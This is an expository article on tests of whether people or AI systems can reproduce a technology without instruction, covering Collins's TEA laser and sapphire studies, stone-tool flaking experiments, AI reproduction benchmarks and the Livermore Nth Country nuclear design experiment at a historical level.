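# Tests of whether people or AI systems can reproduce a technology without instruction

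## What tacit knowledge is and why reproduction reveals it

In a reproduction test, a person, team or AI system tries to produce something that others have already produced, such as a laser, a stone tool, a computer program or a physical theory, without being given instructions. Researchers use these tests to find out how much of the knowledge behind a technology is written down and how much depends on practitioners' skill. They also test whether AI systems that can describe a technology can produce it. Much of the thinking behind the tests comes from philosophers and sociologists who studied how scientists learn from one another, and their best-known case is a laser.

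### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but as the pressure rises the current tends to collapse into an arc. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Its electrical pulses were too short for an arc to build up. They crossed the gas at right angles to the beam, which is why the design is called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

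People who had not built one found it much harder. The sociologist Harry Collins followed their attempts in *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how the ability to make the laser spread from Canada to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each for the names of others. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work. These methods turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

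The laser suited him because he could see whether the knowledge had arrived. Either the device lased or it did not. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the infrared beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. He had planned to compare the laser with early gravitational-wave detectors, and realised while driving across Nevada that he couldn't, because the physicists in that field were still arguing about whether any of their detectors worked. (Collins calls the resulting circle the experimenter's regress.)

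Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and often the first visit was not enough. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the particulars but had never built the device. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

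The written information could also mislead. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this machining impossible. But another laboratory that filed the electrodes roughly from templates and an American laboratory that used lengths of aluminium banister rail both built working lasers.

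Collins's clearest example of what the failed copies were missing is in Physics Today. The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor, which a wire connects to the top electrode. The circuit diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not where to put them, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long. A long wire has high inductance, which resists sudden changes of current, and the laser can't work without very short pulses. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen it done that way.

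The early successful builders did not necessarily know that the length of the wire mattered. They had copied a short wire along with everything else. Bob Harrison had enormous difficulty building a second TEA laser even with his own working one across the room, according to Collins's summaries of his papers on Cardiff University's *Publications* page. So a person can have a working device, and even have built it, without fully understanding why it works.

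### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she stays upright. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride as a whole and is aware of the many small muscular acts behind it only through what they contribute. If she turns her attention to those acts one by one, she can no longer ride well. Polanyi thought that recognising a face or diagnosing a disease had the same structure. A student can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook but still has to see patients to learn what it looks like.

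Polanyi argued that instruction in cycling or swimming succeeds only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the instruction to the act. Through that effort, the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say, so teaching these skills does not require putting all of the knowledge into words.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a task requires but that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store and pass on in words, diagrams, numbers or code. Tacit knowledge can become explicit. The point about the capacitor was tacit in 1971, but people can now state it in a sentence. Other tacit knowledge may never become explicit.

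The philosopher Tim Thornton questions whether the short wire was ever knowledge (Thornton 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). Nobody was responding to the wire's length, which was a by-product of copying. He argues that any account of tacit knowledge has to show both that the thing is tacit and that somebody knows it, and that showing one tends to make the other harder to show. This seems right about the wire. A failed reproduction shows that the materials handed over were insufficient for that builder, but it doesn't show whether the missing piece was in someone's head, in someone's habits or only in the shape of an existing machine.

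### The Q of sapphire

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins returned to the subject with a case in which he could watch some of the transfer happen. The case involved measuring the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q expresses how slowly a material's vibrations die away, and physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

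The method is easy to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to follow the vibration as it dies away. But energy escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, so almost every mistake makes the reading too low. A good result is therefore hard to get by accident, as is a working laser.

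Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow team tried 20 different suspensions on it but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. They still believed him because they had seen how he worked. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford, using American-grown sapphire and with no Russian present.

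Collins used the case to sort what one scientist can learn from another in person into five kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | Tricks that the expert keeps back, or that a journal has no room for | How far to pump down the chamber in exploratory runs. Checkhov pumped for half as long as the Glasgow team, which let him make more attempts |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | The thread should be as short as possible |
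| Ostensive knowledge | Things that people can show or feel but cannot convey in words or pictures | How much grease to put on the thread |
| Unrecognised knowledge | Things the expert does without realising that they matter, which the learner picks up by imitation | Aspects of the choice of thread and the way of clamping it |
| Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge | Abilities that people exercise without knowing how, and can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation | Speaking one's native language grammatically. The sapphire case involved no transfer of this kind |

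The sorting is rough, and Collins himself puts several items, including the grease, under two or three kinds. The Moscow group had written in a book that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and had even named pork fat, but there is no vocabulary for the right amount. Checkhov would sometimes grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team took up the ear method but found that only some members had suitable skin, and their notebook recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". The same Russian book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but nothing on the page showed that the drawing should be copied literally, so a reader could easily take it for a schematic.

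*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), an earlier version of the study, gives a longer-lived example of unrecognised knowledge. Stradivari passed his varnish on to his apprentices, but people at the time of the paper had only just recognised the varnish's importance.

The Glasgow team said that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of consistent readings, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed one. A physicist told Collins something similar about the helium-neon laser, which takes so long to line up that nobody would persist without knowing that it can work: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A person trying to reproduce something therefore has an advantage over its inventor, because they already know it can be done. Collins proposed that papers should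 report how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still took. This information is easy to state explicitly, but journal papers usually omit it.

### Relational, somatic and collective

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later replaced the five kinds with three, distinguished by what keeps the knowledge from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort. It stays tacit because of secrecy, inattention or a wrong guess about what the other person already knows. Henry (2011), a physician reviewing the book in *Tradition and Discovery*, gives the example of a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed, though he could have noticed or she could have told him. Most of what the Glasgow team learned about pumping times and thread lengths looks relational too.

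Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. Polanyi himself worked out a rule for it. A rider who is tilting by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve, on the side of the tilt, whose radius r follows

r ∝ v² / α

so that a larger tilt calls for a tighter curve and a higher speed for a wider one. No human being can ride by calculating this. A machine with faster reactions might, and Collins concludes that such knowledge is explicable in principle even though people cannot use the explanation. Thornton finds this odd. Why should a cyclist's knowledge become any less tacit because a robot somewhere follows a formula? He thinks Collins has run together two questions, whether anyone can spell out a task and how a particular person knows how to do it. For anyone designing a test these do need to be kept apart. A complete written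 method may exist while the person or system under test is unable to act on it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and an individual acquires it by living in that society. The standard example is the rules of a language, which shift with use and context. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, give an example from science, the judgement of which other scientists are skilled and trustworthy, which kept the Glasgow team going through a year of bad readings. Collins regards this as the kind of tacit knowledge that resists being made explicit, and in a 2007 paper summarised by Cardiff University he held that known and foreseeable machines had no access to it. That forecast has held up poorly for language, since AI models trained largely on text now converse fluently with enormous numbers of people, although one can still dispute whether they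 share in the social life that Collins had in mind. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people come to understand one another can explain the same things without any knowledge that belongs to the group.

### Why asking is not enough

Interviews and written exams collect statements, so they miss knowledge that people cannot state, however honest and cooperative they are. In an experiment Polanyi describes, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones. An interviewer would have concluded that they had learned nothing, or something false, though their reactions showed that they had learned the pattern.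 A laser builder in 1971 was in much the same position. If asked for the essential features of his machine, he might well have left out the position of the capacitor, because he had no reason to think of it as a feature.

Questioning people can also make them seem to have an ability they lack. Collins and his colleagues at Cardiff ran imitation games, in which a judge questions people and tries to tell who has a given ability and who is pretending. Cardiff University reports that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour, because the colour-blind people had spent their lives among others who talk about it. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, since few of them had spent much time with anyone who does. Collins himself passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after years of conversation with real ones. He calls this ability to talk expertly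 about a practice without being able to carry it out "interactional expertise". It is real knowledge, and valuable in a manager or a peer reviewer, but it is not enough to get a laser working. This makes it hard to judge an AI system by its answers, because such a test is likely to overestimate a system that has absorbed a great deal of expert talk.

Trying to reproduce a technology avoids both problems because the result doesn't depend on what anyone says. The laser works only if the capacitor is close enough to the electrode, whether or not the builder has ever heard of inductance. Collins reports in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists did not know whether they had the necessary expertise until they tried. He later compared this in *The New Atlantis* to learning a language, where the only test of success is speaking fluently. A failed attempt shows that something is missing but not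 what it is, so someone then has to look for it.

### The parts of a test

In a deliberate test of reproduction, the target is the known artefact, procedure or theory that the agent has to reproduce, such as a TEA laser. The full task is to produce the target in working order. Because that can be slow, costly or dangerous, testers often use a proxy, a more practical measure such as a set of questions about gas discharges or a written plan for building the laser. The imitation games show why a good score on a proxy needs careful interpretation.

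The information condition is the exact list of what the agent receives and what the tester withholds. Examples are "all published articles, but no visits and no telephone calls" and "the articles and a week in a laboratory with a working laser." Leakage is any route by which the withheld answer reaches the agent anyway. Someone in a physics department might hear the answer at a conference, or the answer may already be in an AI model's training data.

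Uplift is how much an aid raises the success rate compared with a group that doesn't have it. Suppose two of ten groups build the laser from articles alone, and seven of ten succeed with the articles and an AI adviser. The adviser's uplift is then 50 percentage points.

### What the laser study could not settle

The laboratories Collins studied were already trying to copy the TEA laser for their own reasons, which makes their effort more convincing than a classroom exercise but the evidence harder to interpret. Designed tests developed separately. In one of them, the Nth Country Experiment, the American government had young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources.

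The study's main weakness is that nobody controlled what information each laboratory had. Each had its own mixture of articles, gossip, visits and prior experience. Laboratories with good contacts may also have had more money or skill, so the study cannot show how much the contact itself contributed. Seven laboratories would also be too few to separate these influences. Collins himself occasionally became part of the network, and once deliberately passed news of one laboratory's progress to another.

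Secrecy also makes the failures harder to interpret. Several of the laboratories saw one another as competitors, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins judged that many of the early articles were meant to do little more than claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Decades later, however, Collins recalled in Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. If the articles were thorough, the failures suggest that the scientists had knowledge they could not express or did not know they had, but if the articles were deliberately thin, some of the failures show only that people keep secrets. The 1974 account is closer to the events and probably more reliable, so the capacitor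 is stronger evidence for tacit knowledge than the number of failures.

Collins qualified his finding. He allowed that a laboratory might succeed from published sources, or reinvent the device without any, and noted that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version. He also thought his case was unusually well suited to his argument, because the field was new and the skill was embodied in visible equipment. By the time he published, a far more detailed article had come out, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its members began by telephoning the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

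## Choosing the question and deciding what to withhold

Collins could not control what information the laser laboratories had, but someone designing a reproduction test can decide in advance what information participants will get. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. People use these tests to answer at least four questions, and a test that works well for one may be useless for the others.

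### Four questions

The simplest question is whether a particular person or AI system already has the knowledge. The tester has to examine that agent, not a similar one, and withhold every instruction, including hints in the wording of the task. Even then, success is ambiguous, because a clever agent may work out the method on the spot. So the tester also needs equally able agents who have never encountered the technology. If they succeed as often, the task doesn't detect prior knowledge. An acknowledged expert's attempt can also help show whether bad equipment is causing everyone to fail.

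A test of whether the public record is sufficient is a test of documents, so the participants should have ordinary training in the field but no experience of the target and no contact with anyone who has made it. The tester gives them everything public and withholds secret papers and personal advice. The Nth Country Experiment had roughly this design. A single success shows that the record was enough for readers of that ability. To interpret failures, the tester needs a second group that gets the same documents and also visits people who have made the target. If only the second group succeeds, the documents were probably missing something.

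A more ambitious question is whether anyone could derive the target from what people knew before it existed. The tester then has to withhold the target and everything later built on it, which is very hard to do with an educated adult or a language model. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposes testing whether an AI agent with no training on human knowledge can rediscover the heliocentric model from observations of the night sky, using only mathematical tools and data that contain no clues. *The Einstein Test* (2025) treats the reproduction of celebrated discoveries as evidence of superintelligence. A useful comparison is to give the same kind of agent the later knowledge. If it still fails, the problem is the agent or the task, and the test doesn't show whether the earlier knowledge was enough.

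To find out whether an aid helps, the tester recruits the people it might help. These are often naive participants, who have no prior training in making the target. The tester gives the aid to a random half and withholds only the aid from the rest, who keep whatever else they would normally use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial by the research group Active Site, explains that a language model's own test scores don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from the model or apply it during a long, complicated task. A model could have all the relevant knowledge and still not help users because they don't know what to ask.

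### What each piece of information is worth

Suppose a device has four dials with ten positions each, and only one of the 10,000 combinations works.

The news that somebody has made the device work changes when a builder should give up, even though it doesn't rule out any combination. A builder with 10,000 combinations to try might start with even odds that one of them works. After 9,000 failures, she should put the chance at only one in eleven, and stopping would be sensible. If she had heard the news, she would know after the same 9,000 failures that the answer was among the last 1,000. Builders of the helium-neon laser had the same advantage. The news helps most when the search is long and discouraging, and very little when a few tries would be enough. It often includes other information too, and anyone who heard about the TEA laser also learned which gas it used and at what pressure.

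Testers find it hard to withhold the fact that a task can be done, because setting the task usually gives it away. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, asked people to get a reward out of a box using the materials in the room. They were careful not to reveal a method, but the request itself implied that the materials were enough. People are more often unaware that a problem has been solved when the work is secret. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled that three wartime projects needed the same integral equation and, because of secrecy, had to solve it independently. He put the delay at six months to a year and probably considerably more. But the projects lacked the solution as well as the knowledge that it existed, so the case can't show how much time that knowledge alone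 would have saved.

Someone can also know that a solution exists without knowing the solution. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly sampled mathematical conjectures, some of which later preprints had already settled. Even when a response began by noting that somebody had proved the conjecture, it did not always simply reproduce the proof.

A technology's name can give away the answer to someone with a library or a model with a large memory, though it is of little use to someone working alone in a workshop. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test in which a language model had to pick which of two candidates, such as dark energy and grey dust, was a scientific reinterpretation. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones, with 60 trials in each condition. The model was right 87% of the time with the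 real names and 48% with every term renamed, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the history. That is probably part of the explanation, but the names also helped on the invented episodes (83% against 25%), which had no history to recall. Renaming made no difference to the episode about relativity, which the model got right every time. So names may help through their ordinary meaning, and removing them may not be enough to disguise a famous case.

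Telling an agent to ignore what it recognises is reasonable, but it is weaker still because it doesn't withhold any information. For example, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) quotes task instructions that require an AI agent to rebuild a program from observed behaviour alone, even if it recognises the program.

A specification lists what the finished target must do. It helps the agent recognise success and may determine one or two of the settings. It can also mislead people, as the electrode equations misled one laser laboratory.

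A working specimen usually reveals more. In *ProgramBench* (2026) and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an AI agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The agent can try any input and look at the output, so the program is a nearly complete specification. A stone flake carries visible marks from the blow that detached it. For this reason, researchers who study stone tools count copying from a finished product as a form of social learning. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* groups it with copying a toolmaker's actions. But a specimen doesn't always reveal which features matter, as Bob Harrison found when he had a working laser across the room.

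A written procedure could in principle set all four dials. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, varied the amount of written help that AI agents received. Their 19 tasks come from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent starts with the code behind one record and tries to match the next, with no hint or with pseudocode, a prose description, a short mock paper or some combination of these. The score is the share of the improvement that the agent recovers:

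(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to nine, it scores 0.5. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, but they were based on models from early 2025 or before, which are now well out of date.

Personal contact can supply settings that nobody knew were important. It is also the hardest item to standardise, because a visitor may demonstrate, correct, encourage and gossip during the same visit.

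Feedback on attempts can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a device has four dials with ten positions each. If the builder learns only whether the whole device works, she may need 10,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, she needs at most 40. A tester therefore has to decide how many attempts the agent gets, and whether it learns only that an attempt failed or also which part was wrong.

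### Stone flaking with increasing instruction

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) separated several of these items in one experiment. In it, 184 students at the University of St Andrews tried to make Oldowan flakes, sharp pieces of stone that early human ancestors were making 2.5 million years ago by hitting a stone core with another stone. The researchers randomly assigned the students to five conditions and gave everyone a flint core and a granite hammerstone to practise with.

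- **Reverse engineering:** the learner saw the tutor's finished flakes but never saw the tutor.
- **Imitation or emulation:** the learner also watched the tutor making flakes, without any interaction.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip.
- **Gestural teaching:** the two could also use any gestures, but no sounds.
- **Verbal teaching:** they could also talk.

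Participants spent five minutes with leather, sticks and flakes of varying quality to learn what made a flake good, then had a five-minute lesson. They then had up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core of roughly a kilogram. In most cases the learner then became tutor to the next person, in chains of up to five or ten people. A trained experimenter taught the first learner in each of the six chains per condition. Participants earned between £10 and £20 depending on their results, and in the teaching conditions a tutor's pay also depended on the pupil's results.

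The researchers weighed and measured 6,214 pieces of flint. They judged whether each could serve as a cutting tool and gave it a quality score based on its mass, diameter and length of cutting edge. The figures below are their estimates for the first learner in a chain.

| Measure | Reverse engineering | Imitation | Basic teaching | Gestural teaching | Verbal teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality of flakes | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
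| Usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Usable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
| Share of core used | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a blow gave a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Total quality nearly doubled from reverse engineering to verbal teaching. The 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, were 9.2 to 17.9 for reverse engineering and 17.0 to 31.9 for verbal teaching. Learners who watched the tutor did little better than those who only saw the flakes. The share of usable flakes rose once the tutor could correct the learner's grip. Adding gesture and speech improved other measures but not this share.

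The advantage shrank along the chains, and by the fifth learner the conditions looked much alike. Transcripts of the verbal lessons show that part of the reason was that correct advice about the angle of the core's edge disappeared quickly, though advice about the edge itself lasted longer.

This design is a good test of whether an aid helps, but Morgan and colleagues also drew conclusions about prehistory. They argued that toolmaking favoured the evolution of teaching and language, and that the more complex tools that came later may have required teaching or a simple proto-language. Tennie, Premo and colleagues (2017), in *Resetting the null hypothesis*, objected that such studies assume early toolmakers learned the technique from one another. They preferred to begin with a thought experiment, the Island Test, in which an individual grows up alone with suitable stone and a reason to cut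 something. If that individual makes a typical flake, nobody needed to pass on the method.

Even in the lowest condition of the 2015 experiment, participants had much more information than they would have on the island. They had handled finished flakes, and their information sheet had told them to strike a flint core with a hammerstone. Snyder and colleagues came closer to the island's conditions. They gave each of 28 people a glass hemisphere, a river cobble and a granite block, and allowed up to four hours to open a box held shut by a rope. The experimenters followed a script that called everything an "object" and never mentioned cutting. A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 participants had known no stone-flaking technique. All 25 used at least one, and 22 of them made and used cutting tools without help. Two people who had never heard of stone tools made their first after 21 and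 23 minutes.

Cuartero Monteagudo, a specialist in experimental archaeology at the Spanish research centre CENIEH, replied that everybody knows glass cuts, so no participant was free of cultural knowledge. The objection is fair, and 22 of the 25 had also seen stone tools before. But the solution was not obvious, since participants made an average of about 12 attempts that didn't involve cutting before they first did anything that might have produced a tool. The experiment makes it hard to argue that modern adults need instruction in the technique, but it is much weaker evidence about their distant ancestors. Morgan, writing with Derex in *The Cultural Transmission of Technological Skills*, now accepts that teaching and language are unlikely to be strictly necessary, but still holds that they may improve transmission.

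In the same chapter, Derex and Morgan question what the 2015 participants learned. Control over stone improves over decades of practice, and these people made tools for no more than half an hour. Derex and Morgan think they picked up basic knowledge, such as how to hold the stones and roughly where to hit, but remained poor at the skill. The original paper had argued that the short lesson was enough to compare rates of learning, and predicted that more time would at first widen the gaps. Even two hours may be too short. In *Testing the effect of learning conditions and individual motor/cognitive differences*, Pargeter, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained 23 people for that long and could not detect improvement from learning, although active teaching did make the results less variable.

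Researchers also disagree about whether speech helps. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, taught 71 students through gesture, speech, both or neither. Speech alone did no better than no instruction, and speech with gesture did not significantly beat gesture alone. They also pointed out that the 2015 study had only a handful of chains in each condition. But their own speech-and-gesture group had just 11 people, and its average flake quality was higher than with gesture alone (3.8 against 3.0), so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

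In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) criticised earlier experiments for giving people stones of different shapes, because shape affects the result. Morgan and colleagues had adjusted for the weight of each core but not its shape. Lombao and colleagues gave 30 novices identical blocks and taught them a particular method of turning the core after each flake. Learners taught by gesture produced 59% of their flakes by this method while the expert worked alongside them, but only 5% when they worked alone. For learners who could also talk, the figure fell from 80% to 53%. Both groups made about as many flakes alone as they had with the expert, so counting only flakes would have missed most of the benefit of talking.

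### Choosing a target

The result should be checkable without relying on anyone's opinion of the agent. A laser that burns the wall is ideal, and a program whose output matches the original is nearly as good. A measure with several grades is better than pass or fail, which can hide differences. Morgan and colleagues raised this problem with an earlier stone-tool study, in which the experimenter simply judged whether each person had succeeded.

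Somebody also needs to have already made the target, preferably with the same materials and equipment that the agent will get. Zhao and colleagues reran the human record-holders' code on their own machines and got almost exactly the original times. Without such a check, an agent's failure might only mean that the task was impossible under the test conditions. This requirement can conflict with the need to avoid leakage, because the targets most clearly shown to be feasible are often the ones that people have written about most, so an obscure target may be better than a famous one for testing an AI system.

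The test must allow the agent enough attempts. If a skill takes years to acquire, a two-hour session will mostly measure the skills people already had. The tester can choose a simpler target or allow more time, but shouldn't treat early failure as evidence that the agent can't acquire the knowledge from the materials.

Both the attempt and its result can be dangerous. Testers can manage the risk from flying stone chips with protective equipment, but a successful test involving a weapon or a pathogen could create the danger they want to measure. They can stop at a paper design or choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, but then they have to show that the result applies to the dangerous case.

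The main tests in this field differ widely in what they give and withhold. The "command line" entry for MirrorCode is based on the newsletter Import AI (2026) and means that the agent can use the program only by typing commands.

| Test | Given | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| TEA laser laboratories | Articles, and whatever contacts each laboratory had | Nothing by design, though rivals kept secrets |
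| Nth Country Experiment | A goal and public sources | Secret information |
| Morgan and colleagues | Core, hammerstone, finished flakes | Sight of the tutor, correction, gesture or speech, depending on the group |
| Snyder and colleagues | A goal and suitable materials | Any example, technique or mention of cutting |
| Zhao and colleagues | The previous record's code, with or without hints | The new record's code |
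| *ProgramBench* | A working program and its documentation | Source code and internet access |
| Epoch AI's MirrorCode | A working program, through the command line | Source code, the web and some of the scoring tests |
| *The Einstein Test* | Knowledge from before a discovery | The discovery and what followed from it |
| Active Site trial | Laboratory tasks, with AI help for one group | AI help for the comparison group |

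## Tests on people given a goal but no method

In some reproduction tests, participants receive a goal and have to work out the method themselves. In the best-known of these, a weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists in the 1960s to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Archaeologists and primatologists later developed similar tests.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a government could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. How fast the weapons spread would depend partly on this. American intelligence analysts used to ask which country would be the fourth to get them, but after France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country problem", since any number of others might follow. Much of what outsiders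 know about the experiment comes from declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington.

The laboratory started with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 to join the laboratory's regular staff. All three were new to weapons design but were very good physicists, so Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* is only half right to describe them as a ragtag group chosen for their ignorance. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, put all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, he suggested not.

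The team had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield. The rules did not define that phrase, but a few such weapons were supposed to make a real difference to a small country's foreign relations. The team could use anything unclassified and run calculations on the laboratory's computers. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" ruled that they could afford only one kind of nuclear material. They were not allowed to see any secrets, but they needed security clearances because American law treated whatever they worked out about weapons design as secret from the moment they thought of it.

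The laboratory kept the team apart from the rest of the staff and told them to conscientiously avoid classified information. An informal committee oversaw the work and communicated with the team only in writing. Frank explained that raised eyebrows and surprised expressions were well-known security leaks. An expert's reaction to an idea could tell a physicist something he couldn't learn in a library. Writing also left a record of what the committee told the team. The team's report included an appendix on what its members had known about nuclear weapons beforehand and on possible leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in published sources. Including such an appendix is good practice, but government reviewers have removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much leaked.

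The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished the draft of its final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

### Whether the design would have worked

Nobody built the device, so the verdict rested on calculations and expert opinion. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique for the project's report, most of which is still secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, collected the sentences that are public, which are unenthusiastic. The laboratory's calculations, which used computer programs unavailable to the team, did not match two of the team's figures. The reviewers also thought the team's confidence in the expected size of the explosion was unwarranted.

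Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found no evidence of success apart from a remark Dobson recalled decades later. After the team's last briefing at Livermore, Frank told the two remaining members that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein suspected the explosion would have been considerably smaller, if the device had exploded at all. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also treats the outcome as undetermined.

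Documents that the National Security Archive has since published strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Frank told government audiences at the time that it was a success, and a State Department official called the design workable in a notice. Neither judgment is independent, since Frank edited the project's report and the official had learned about the work from a briefing. But Frank was an experienced designer with access to the classified data, and his verdict is compatible with the critique, because a bomb can explode without performing as its designers predicted. The design would probably have worked, though the team had no way to know how well.

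The result is limited because the team only had to produce a design on paper, and never had to obtain nuclear material or make and assemble the parts. Its members also knew that a bomb was possible, and could read two decades of physics and engineering published since 1945. They noted both advantages when they compared their position with that of the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. A small country might not have physicists this good, or anything like Livermore's library and computers. Since there was only one team, nobody knows how often a similar team would have failed.

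The participants' motives may have affected the result too. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. Eby and Germain thought this was natural for scientists, but suspected a real government would care more about quick results. So three person-years is not a reliable estimate of how long a determined government would need.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

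Besides the Livermore physicists, undergraduates at Princeton and MIT also reportedly drafted roughly feasible nuclear weapon designs from public sources. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, mentioned these cases but argued that explicit knowledge was not enough to get from a general design to a working weapon. They thought that designers also relied on tacit knowledge, which designers passed on by working together, and that people could therefore "uninvent" nuclear weapons in a limited sense. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, that knowledge might die with the people who had it. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the old documents.

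The fullest version of their evidence is in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article. That version begins with Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple turned out to be difficult. The Nth Country Experiment tested something close to the theoretical work that Oppenheimer thought a handful of people could do.

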